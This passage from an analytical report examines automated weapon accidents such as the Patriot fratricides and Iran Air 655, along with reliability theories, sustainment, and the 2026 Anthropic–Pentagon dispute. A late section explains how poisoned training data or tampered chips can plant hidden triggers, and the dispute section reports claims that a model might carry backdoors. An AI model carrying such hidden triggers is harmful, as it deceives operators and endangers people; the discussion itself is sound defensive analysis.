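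On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 near Karbala and killed him as he flew back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) describes the accident based on Central Command's summary of its investigation. According to this account, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that it was among the targets. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

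Hawley describes the decisive moment differently. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The ballistic missile it fired at was a false track produced by radar interference. The Patriot's newest interceptor carries its own seeker, which switches on near the target, and this seeker found the F/A-18.

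Both versions could describe the same order, which Central Command treats as an order to launch and Hawley as an order to get ready. Hawley's version better explains how a precaution led to a launch, although he doesn't say how he knows what the director intended.

The agreement between the two batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Patriot radars working close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, which Ding calls "ghost tracks". If that happened here, both reports came from the same interference, and the second added little evidence of a real missile.

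An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews in both shootdowns had followed their training. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would not discipline anyone.

### Remedies after 2003

The Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' operations, first responded by withdrawing their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be obtained, so in Hawley's view this removed the Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

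Later changes were more technical. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) mentions satellite radios for battalion command posts and software that classifies aircraft better. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode 4, set up safe return corridors for aircraft and give operators more control. Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The board also accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack would require largely automatic operation.

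Hawley and Ding both doubt that more operator control is enough. Hawley argues that people are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and cites a general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He wants crews to train longer on hard cases and stay in the job long enough to become good at it.

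Ding thinks even experienced operators could not have done much, because the faulty IFF left them with so little time and information. He blames a development process in which soldiers tried out the software only when it was almost finished.

Training probably mattered more in the Tornado case than Ding allows. He cites Scharre's finding that operational tests had shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. A crew that knew of this error would have had a reason to wait a few seconds. Progress since then seems limited. In 2017 Hawley wrote that trainees now learned to question the computer's classifications, but their courses were not much longer, and errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

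### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, fifteen years before the Patriot cases, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Patriot crews had believed a computer's wrong answer, whereas the Vincennes crew believed something that contradicted the correct data on its screens. The ship's Aegis combat system, which joins a long-range radar, computers, displays and missiles, could automate the whole sequence from tracking to firing. On this occasion, however, the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, so Aegis served as a decision-support system.

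Rogers was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer warnings. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes and had less than one minute to decide.

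The crew's first error was to misidentify the airliner. An operator received an IFF code that Iranian F-14 fighters were known to use. He had set the range gate, the area from which his equipment accepted replies, over Bandar Abbas, and the gate did not follow the departing aircraft unless he moved it by hand. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, carried unusually far by atmospheric conditions. The F-14 code appeared only once, while the ship's main radar system showed only the airliner's actual code, of a type that civil aircraft use. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but the air-defence team treated it as an F-14 from then on.

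The second error was about altitude. The ship's data tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily and was above 13,000 feet when Rogers gave the order. But a petty officer kept reporting, eventually yelling, that it was descending and speeding up. His own display would have shown the opposite. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without glancing at the console in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

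The cause of the petty officer's error is still disputed. Medical experts who advised the investigation proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is convinced that an attack has begun may reject information that doesn't fit. Ding puts more weight on the displays, which didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator. Operators had to compare altitude readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper. An airliner that climbs 1,500 feet a minute, for example, gains only 250 feet in ten seconds, which is easy to misjudge in a battle.

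Software may also have been a cause. Aegis gives each aircraft a track number, and Ding describes evidence that it automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131 without alerting the crew. The number 4474 then went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked about 4474 would have heard, correctly, that that aircraft was descending. This would explain why three other crew members shared the petty officer's belief, although they may have just heard him say it.

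Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it alone was decisive, since an attacker could also have been climbing at that range. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Both considered the decision to fire reasonable given what Rogers had been told. The chairman held Iran mainly responsible, but he recommended that the Navy look into marking aircraft as "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screens.

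The crew of a similar cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an incoming missile and shot it down over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, during operations against Houthi missiles and drones. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation criticised the captain's decision to fire and found that the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of its carrier group. As on the Vincennes, a person ordered the shot, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented it.

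### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a computerised, twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 others during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. People disagree about whether automation played any part.

*Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reports the first detailed account, which the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave to parliament. According to Lekota, eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart and facing north. Technicians had just finished repairing one of them when it fired a burst that lasted an eighth of a second. In an early Mail & Guardian account, however, the gun swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazine was empty, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. These accounts cannot both be right, since firing even 250 rounds in an eighth of a second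 would require a rate of 2,000 rounds a second.

In January 2008 a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono reported that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. The board's technical committee also learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. The board and the police ruled out negligence and a software fault, according to ITWeb.

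Richard Young, an engineer, was not convinced. He told ITWeb he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times during trials. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop the gun from swinging, but it knocked the poles down. He had also heard that Oerlikon had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. South Africa automated it anyway, and did so without Oerlikon's help because the country was under an arms embargo.

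The physical evidence supports the board's explanation. An inspection found broken spring pins in ten of the army's 48 guns, according to Army Technology, so the part was weak. But Young could be partly right, because powered, computer-controlled movement may have strained the pins more than the original designers expected. A record of the commands the computer sent to the motors would help settle this. If the board is right, the gun did not select a target, and the accident was more like one with factory machinery than an error by an autonomous weapon.

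### What is missing from the record

The table compares the four fatal accidents.

| Accident | Cause | Human role | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Crew misidentified the aircraft and misreported its altitude | Captain decided to fire | Clearer displays and research on stress (recommended) |
| Tornado, 2003 | Overly broad target profile, no IFF reply | Isolated crew trusted the computer's label | IFF check after take-off, cockpit warning for every IFF failure |
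| F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track | Officer ordered a launch, or readied launchers that were in automatic mode | Air Force permission for each shot, better radios and software |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Broken part, possibly strained by automation | Technicians had just repaired the gun | Inspection of the army's other guns |

These cases became public because the victims were allies, fellow soldiers or a planeload of civilians. Near misses rarely get the same attention. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriots almost attacking friendly aircraft in 1991, but gives no count. A published inquiry is probably also less likely when an automated weapon kills a few civilians on enemy territory.

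Even the published inquiries have gaps. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Central Command took 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18, and according to The Washington Post the summary does not explain why the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile. Ding argues that boards of inquiry consist mostly of military operators, who avoid implicating the officials who bought the system. He counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the official report on the Vincennes and none to RCA. The British board did examine the Patriot's programmed criteria, but the record as a whole probably overstates the crews' share of the blame relative to the designers'.

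Public records also leave out successes. Armed forces do not publish how many hours their air defences spend in automatic mode, so outsiders cannot calculate an accident rate. They do not publish how often operators stopped a launch that would have hit the wrong aircraft either, although this would be the most direct evidence of what human supervision achieves.

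## Whether accidents can be prevented, and how far one fault can spread

Armed forces usually repair the fault that caused an accident, but whether this also prevents the next one depends on why accidents happen. The sociologist Charles Perrow thinks that some technologies must fail occasionally, however careful people are, while high reliability theorists think that a well-run organisation can keep failures very rare. Jeffrey Ding traces many military accidents to decisions made years earlier, when officials order the software and contractors write it.

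### Normal accident theory

Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, developed his theory from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The argument has four steps:

1. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand.
2. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in.
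3. Extra safety devices make the system more complex, which creates new ways for it to fail.
4. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore have a serious accident sooner or later, even if everyone tries hard to prevent one.

"Normal" here means that the accident follows from the design of the system, not that it happens often.

In Scharre's account of Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaking seal shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that showed its position. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and twenty minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion. Scharre sees the same pattern in the Patriot's shootdown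 of the F/A-18 in 2003, where radar interference combined with an officer's misunderstanding of his own system.

It is hard to say which accidents the theory covers. In a later essay, *Normal Accidents* in The Montreal Review, Perrow reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe and two or more failures interact unexpectedly. He excludes the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which Scharre includes. Even Three Mile Island may not meet this standard, since Perrow also says that the company's staff did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents.

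A claim that accidents are inevitable also needs to include a rate. If a system has a 1% chance of an accident each year, an accident becomes more likely than not after 69 years. If the annual chance is 1 in 10,000, that takes about 6,900 years. An accident is inevitable in the long run at either rate, but only the first rate should worry a navy that keeps its ships for 40 years. Scharre adds that nobody can predict the rate accurately for such systems, so the theory is more useful for explaining why to expect surprises than for estimating how many there will be.

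In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object to the third step. They agree that backup devices can cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also make a system safer by simplifying it, removing a hazard or loosening the links between parts. They can also limit the harm without foreseeing every cause. Lifeboats, for example, are useful whatever sinks the ship. In air defence, keeping friendly aircraft away from a battery would prevent fratricide regardless of why the computer misread its radar.

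### High reliability theory

Some organisations do dangerous, complicated work every day and seldom fail. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe flight operations on US aircraft carriers, which they studied alongside air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid. They credit the good record to the crews' habits. If they are right, accidents depend heavily on how people run a technology, and other organisations could copy those habits.

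Aircraft carriers' safety record is surprising because almost the whole crew changes every 40 months or so. Rochlin and colleagues think the turnover helps, because it forces everyone to keep teaching and learning, and newcomers question old routines. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck must stop flights if he sees a danger, and nobody punishes him if he was wrong. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training before deployment to save money, the researchers saw the risks to crew and equipment rise.

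A Patriot crew with similar habits might have questioned the computer more often. But Dulac and colleagues argue that the theory's examples are loosely coupled systems, which Perrow's theory would predict to be safe. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that they have time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send an aircraft elsewhere. An air-defence crew cannot delay an incoming missile. Dulac and colleagues also dispute the safety record, since carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities.

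The habits may not spread far or last long either. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, the original studies covered subunits, such as the flight deck, which may not represent the whole organisation. APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety, describes how an American submarine lost its culture of reliability within hours when the sonar operator and another technician did not question their commanding officer.

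The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is stronger evidence that an organisation can reduce accidents. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy introduced strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Better technology may explain some of the improvement, but the drop is large. Scharre nevertheless doubts that many armed forces could apply such standards to all their autonomous weapons. Much of SUBSAFE concerns design and construction, which the carrier studies barely cover.

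### Ding's argument about software procurement

In *Machine Failing*, Ding argues that both older theories consider a system too late, after it has entered service. He cites a study of military aviation accidents, according to which 70–90% of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage. American military software has typically followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials set the requirements, contractors design and write the program, and operators try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. Developers therefore discover confusing displays and unexpected uses late, and even known faults may stay in place. Ding recommends developing software in short cycles and letting operators try each version.

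His clearest example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain's collision with an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, which killed ten sailors. The ship had touch-screen steering with a backup mode that let crew at different stations take control, and they became confused about who controlled which propeller. The captain often used this mode, which removed some safeguards, partly because he did not understand the automated functions. His workaround increased the danger, although high reliability theorists favour letting experienced operators work around the rules. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on designing equipment for people, and when it surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

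Ding contrasts this with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, had developed the flight-planning program in short cycles with its users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was only one mission, and that an error there would have had different consequences from a mistaken missile launch.

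Ding's sample is also weak because all three of his accident cases involve software developed with the waterfall process. If most military software is developed that way, most accidents will involve it even if the process is harmless. Comparing accident rates under both methods would be more convincing. Ding also accepts that the false missile tracks in the F/A-18 case fit normal accident theory best, because developers would have had trouble finding them in advance.

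The explanations are compatible, since poor procurement can produce a needlessly complex weapon and leave its crew unable to manage it. But for narrow weapons, the public record supports Ding more than Perrow. A close-in gun is tightly coupled because it fires within seconds, but it is not very complex. Somebody knew about the Patriot's confusion of aircraft with missiles, its clock error and the Vincennes's poor altitude display before anyone died, so these accidents were preventable in principle. But hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were, because engineers also warn about many faults that never hurt anyone.

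### How large one accident can become

Scharre argues that an autonomous weapon differs from a soldier in how its mistakes repeat. A soldier may shoot at a friendly vehicle, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. A weapon with a faulty target profile attacks whatever fits the profile until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons with the same software may do the same. The largest possible accident is therefore:

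wrong engagements = engagements per minute × minutes until stopped or empty × units sharing the fault

Take a weapon that carries six missiles and fires two a minute, so it is empty after three minutes.

| Situation | Engagements per minute | Minutes | Units | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weapon, crew stops it after a minute | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One weapon, nobody stops it | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
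| 50 weapons, crews stop them after a minute | 2 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 50 weapons, nobody stops them | 2 | 3 | 50 | 300 |

These are upper limits, because the formula assumes that every weapon always finds a wrong target to shoot at. A faulty weapon over an empty sea may do no harm. Multiplying the result by the share of engagements that are wrong would give an expected number.

Scharre's comparison of anti-radar weapons shows how a weapon's design affects the likelihood and number of wrong attacks. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and searches only a small area near its intended target. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has more chances to find a wrong target, but it can attack only once. A reusable drone with several missiles could make several wrong attacks in one flight. A hundred Harpies with the same fault could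 make a hundred wrong attacks, and their operators might be unable to recall them.

If a person must approve every shot, the crew can refuse the next one after seeing a mistake. Scharre thinks human involvement kept the Patriot's errors in 2003 from turning into mass fratricide. His claim is plausible in the case of the Tornado, because other friendly aircraft could have met the same broad criteria that it did. But nobody knows how many aircraft an unsupervised Patriot would have shot down.

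He slightly overstates the contrast with soldiers. The Patriot crews had the same training, saw the same kind of display and had all learned to trust it, so they could easily have made the same mistake. Differences between people help only if they judge for themselves. Identical software also has an advantage, because one update can correct every copy, while retraining thousands of soldiers takes much longer. But the update has to arrive in time, and at Dhahran it arrived too late.

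### One fault in a hundred weapons

A common-cause failure occurs when one shared fault makes many units fail at once. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner flying out of Miami in the 1980s that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off three newly fitted oil plugs. Having three engines protects an aircraft when one breaks down at random, but not when mechanics make the same mistake on all of them.

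Suppose an army uses 100 weapons at a time, each with a 1% chance of failing. In one fleet, the weapons fail independently, perhaps because of worn parts. In the other, they share a software fault that causes all of them to fail together or not at all.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per use | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no weapon fails | 37% | 99% |
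| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% |

The average is the same, but the second fleet is far more dangerous if the army can cope with one bad weapon but not a hundred. It also looks safer at first. The army would have a 60% chance of using it 50 times without a failure, whereas the first fleet would soon have some broken weapons for engineers to examine. A clean record is therefore weak evidence against a shared fault. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

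Real fleets have both independent and shared faults, and even a small shared risk accounts for most of the chance that many weapons will fail at once. If a tenth of each weapon's 1% risk comes from a shared fault, all 100 will fail together about once in 1,000 uses. That is about 13,000 times as likely as ten or more independent failures in the first fleet.

Weapons that share a fault do not always fail at the same moment, though. The Patriot's clock error grew with running time, so a battery that had run for 100 hours could fail while a recently restarted one still worked. An army could also buy weapons with different software, which helps against programming mistakes. However, Dulac and colleagues point out that most software-related accidents come from wrong requirements. If two teams receive the same wrong description of an enemy missile, they may write different programs, but a weapon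 running either one could mistake an airliner for a missile and shoot it down.

### Escalation between automated systems

Two opposing systems could also make each other's errors worse. Suppose two navies patrol a strait with armed drones, and one drone misreads a turn as an attack and fires. The other navy's drones shoot back, as programmed, and nearby drones on both sides detect the missiles and fire too. Every drone after the first may be working as its designers intended. Neither navy could have tested for this properly, because the other's software is secret. By the time officers understand what is happening, they have losses to explain and may not believe that the first shot was a mistake.

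Patrols matter because a reusable drone can carry weapons into a tense area before any fighting starts. Launching a Harpy amounts to a decision to use force, because it cannot return.

Scharre compares this danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% within minutes. US regulators found that an automated program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and that high-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and drove prices down. The explanation is disputed, and deliberate deception may have played a part, since the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market in 2015. The trading programs seem at least to have made the fall worse. In *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, published by Defense One, Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war".

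War is more dangerous than a stock market in that no outside authority can halt a battle, whereas exchanges introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Other differences make a runaway exchange of fire less likely. Trading programs can react to each other many times a second, while missiles take time to arrive and launchers run out of them. Many narrow weapons could not take part. Two warships with close-in guns in automatic mode can sit opposite each other for days without firing, because each gun fires only at objects coming towards its ship. The comparison works best for weapons that can attack the other side's forces and that treat its reaction as a new threat.

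A clash between machines becomes a war only if leaders continue it, and the political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 1995 that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. But leaders and officers need time to doubt what they see. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought five were too few for a real first strike and reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. A system programmed to respond to five missiles would have acted on the false alarm.

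## Dependence on parts, maintenance and software suppliers

A weapon can also fail because its battery never arrives, a broken pump takes a month to replace, or engineers haven't trained its software on current camouflage. Sustainment is the supply, repair and updating that keep a weapon usable after delivery. It determines how often an army can use its autonomous weapons. It also gives suppliers some power over those weapons, and in 2026 the US government and an AI company went to court over the extent of that power.

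### What one small attack drone needs

Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, and most of its expendable models cost less than $1,000 each, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, wrote the study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The table lists what such a drone needs, the source of each item, and what the drone can do without it.

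| Item | Source | Drone without it |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and magnets | China for rare earths, and for the motors in many Pentagon-approved drones | Cannot fly |
| Battery | Mostly China | Cannot fly |
| Cheap chips for flight control, radio and sensors | A market that China is on course to control | Cannot fly, or flies blind |
| Processor for onboard AI | The US and its allies, for example Nvidia's Jetson | A pilot steers all the way |
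| Link to the pilot | Radio, or a fibre-optic cable that resists jamming | Can only finish an attack alone, if it has the software |
| Navigation | Satellite signals, or a camera and stored satellite images | The pilot steers by video |
| Recognition and guidance software | Specialist firms such as Ukraine's The Fourth Law, at $300 a module | A pilot steers all the way |
| Updates | Battlefield footage and engineers to label it | Works, but recognises new targets less well |

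A drone can fly without the parts that make it autonomous, but not without a motor or a battery. The American lead in advanced chips therefore gives less leverage over an enemy's drones than China's position in batteries and magnets does. Russia also obtains Jetson processors through grey-market dealers, which further weakens the American leverage.

The quantities are large enough to empty a stockpile quickly. If each of the 9,000 drones has four motors, Ukraine needs 36,000 motors a day, and a reserve of a million would last four weeks. One missing item is also enough to stop production. If a factory needs eight items and each independently has a 95% chance of arriving on time, all eight will arrive on time only 66% of the time. The delays are not independent if most of the items come from one country, because its government could stop exporting all of them at once. That would be a common-cause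 failure in the factory rather than the weapon.

The United States is poorly placed to replace Chinese suppliers. Chinese drones make up 90% of its commercial drone market and over 80% of the world's. American rules limit Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer claimed that this makes building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". That figure is hard to believe as a general rule. Wages explain some of the gap, but they differ by only about a factor of ten. A Ukrainian drone worker earns about $500 a month and a comparable American over $5,000. Despite these rules, many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. SkyFall, a Ukrainian company with a British partner, won a Pentagon competition for cheap drones, but Ukraine still needs Chinese parts too.

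More money would help only slowly. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, a company that builds unmanned ships, told Steckler that some electronic components for motors have two or three suppliers worldwide, often none in the United States. His company also competes with builders of AI data centres, who buy the same Caterpillar engines for their generators.

SpektreWorks, an American company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone called LUCAS, which it copied from the Iranian Shahed. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. But Steckler notes that nobody knows how many the company can make, and a war on Ukraine's scale would use thousands a day.

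### Availability

Expendable drones need a steady supply of new ones. Reusable weapons, such as an air-defence battery, a close-in gun or an armed boat, also need repair. Engineers measure the result as availability, the share of time in which a system is usable:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time out of action)

A system that runs for 50 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is usable for 50 hours out of every 60, or 83% of the time. If each repair also has to wait 90 hours for parts, the system is usable for 50 hours out of every 150, or 33% of the time.

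| Situation | Hours between failures | Hours of repair | Hours waiting for parts | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts on site | 50 | 10 | 0 | 83% |
| Slow delivery | 50 | 10 | 90 | 33% |
| Slow delivery, twice as reliable | 100 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| Faster delivery | 50 | 10 | 10 | 71% |

In this example, keeping spare parts in stock helps more than a redesign that halves the number of breakdowns. It is probably also cheaper, but only while a supplier still sells the parts.

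Low availability also means that a navy needs a larger fleet and is less able to predict how many systems will be ready. To have four ready on average, it needs about five systems at 83% availability and twelve at 33%. If the systems break down independently, at least four will be ready 80% of the time in the fleet of five, but only 61% of the time in the fleet of twelve.

A system that is ready at the start of a task may still break down during it. If a failure is equally likely at any hour, the system in the example has a 90% chance of completing a five-hour patrol and a 62% chance of completing a 24-hour one. The chance that it is ready and then completes the 24-hour patrol is about 50% with parts on site and 20% with slow delivery.

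Availability does not measure whether a weapon is working correctly. The Patriot battery at Dhahran would have been logged as available, although it could no longer track a Scud. Counting hours of operation may even have encouraged the crew to leave it on. Repairs can also introduce faults, although the Lohatla inquiry blamed a weak part and not the technicians who had just worked on the gun.

### How new drones have done in the field

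Public evidence about reliability is mostly anecdotal and rarely includes failure rates. Steckler writes that expensive American systems struggled early in the war in Ukraine, and that Ukrainian fighters criticised them for it. One was the Switchblade, a loitering munition that costs about $100,000. The Pentagon nevertheless bought it for its Replicator programme, which was supposed to deliver several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025. By then it had delivered hundreds, mostly Switchblades. Two officials blamed the shortfall on bureaucracy, including a selection committee of officers who may have lacked technical expertise.

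Some American firms later did better by testing and changing their products at the front. Companies owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, now make interceptors and attack drones that have flown thousands of missions. The number of missions does not show how many succeeded, but units at war are unlikely to keep launching a drone that seldom works.

The US Army's results from teaming helicopters with drones depended on how it ran the teams. In Iraq in 2006, a brigade teamed Apache helicopters with a mix of armed and unarmed drones and kept upgrading its equipment. Its commander said its mission success rate rose from 80% to as much as 95%. In 2014 the Army began a fixed pairing of Apaches with one model of surveillance drone, the Shadow. The Shadow became obsolete, and some units left theirs at home when they went to war because they had more reliable aircraft. The Army continued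 the programme until 2025, and was still publishing papers about its effectiveness in 2024, after announcing that it would end.

Steckler served in one of these units, which won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. He blames a culture that promotes officers who report success. His account is one participant's view of a surveillance drone, but the same incentives could easily affect tests of an armed one. If he is right, official reports on new autonomous weapons may also make them look more reliable than they are.

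Gray says that unmanned boats are still worse than people at noticing whales and dolphins, because developers have too few recordings for training. A boat that misses a whale may also miss a swimmer or a small fishing boat, though Gray does not make this claim.

### Compromised parts and training data

A supplier, or someone who gets access to its factory, can also deliver a working part with a hidden fault. A flight controller might include a few extra instructions that switch off the motors when a particular radio signal arrives. Test flights would never trigger them, and an inspector with only the finished chip would have trouble finding them. If every drone in a fleet has the same controller, one signal could bring them all down.

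Training data can contain a similar hidden fault. Suppose engineers train a recogniser on 100,000 pictures, and an enemy inserts 200 pictures of tanks with a white stripe, labelled "tractor". The recogniser may learn to treat the stripe as a sign of a tractor. It will still do well on a test of 1,000 ordinary pictures, because none of them shows a striped tank. The enemy can then paint the stripe on its real tanks. The opposite trick, which makes a weapon attack tractors, is easier to detect if the test set contains plenty of tractors.

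China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and attacking the places that store it. An enemy may be able to corrupt data without breaking into a computer, by using decoys. If a Ukrainian drone operator films an inflatable tank and labels it as real, software retrained on that footage becomes slightly more likely to mistake inflatable tanks for real ones.

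Too little data can also cause problems, even if nobody has tampered with it. Steckler contrasts the 500,000 hours of driving in a data set from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, with the small amount of data that armed forces have. In 2024 the manager of a US Army AI project said that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled. According to an official of the US Navy's AI task force, the Navy records only a tiny fraction of what its ships' sensors produce.

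### Late updates

A recognition model does not wear out, but the enemy's vehicles change. To keep up, somebody must film the new camouflage, label the pictures, retrain the model, test it again and get it to every drone. If the enemy changes its appearance at regular intervals and each change requires a new model, then, as long as the update takes less than one interval:

share of time with a current model = 1 − (update delay / time between changes)

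If targets change their appearance every eight weeks and each update takes two weeks, the model is current 75% of the time. If an update takes six weeks, that falls to 25%. If it takes eight weeks or more, each model is out of date by the time it arrives. An out-of-date model can still be useful, since a new coat of paint may fool it only sometimes, but its old test results no longer measure how well it performs.

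Steckler says AI develops in cycles of weeks, while the Pentagon's procurement process suits twenty-year programmes. At Dhahran the corrected software took ten days to reach the battery and arrived a day late. Sending a file today is faster than flying a tape to Saudi Arabia, but labelling, testing and approval still take time. An army that skips these steps to save a few weeks may send the same new error to every drone it owns.

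### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A software supplier can influence a weapon in four main ways: keeping remote access to the software, building limits into it, restricting its use by contract, or refusing to provide new versions. A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose large language model, involved all four. Claude is not a narrow autonomous weapon, but the supplier of a drone's recognition software could make similar demands.

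According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon began using a government version of Claude in March 2025 and in the autumn told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

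On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use a wartime production law to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do business with it. The government formalised the designation in early March under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

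The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a supplier that might interfere during a war. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during operations, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called the company for permission in real time. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, objects to a company that benefits from being part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". In its view, such decisions belong to officials who are accountable to the public.

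Anthropic replied that it had no such power. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what users type. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits, which existed only in the contract. At a hearing in May, its lawyer argued that the government could choose not to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

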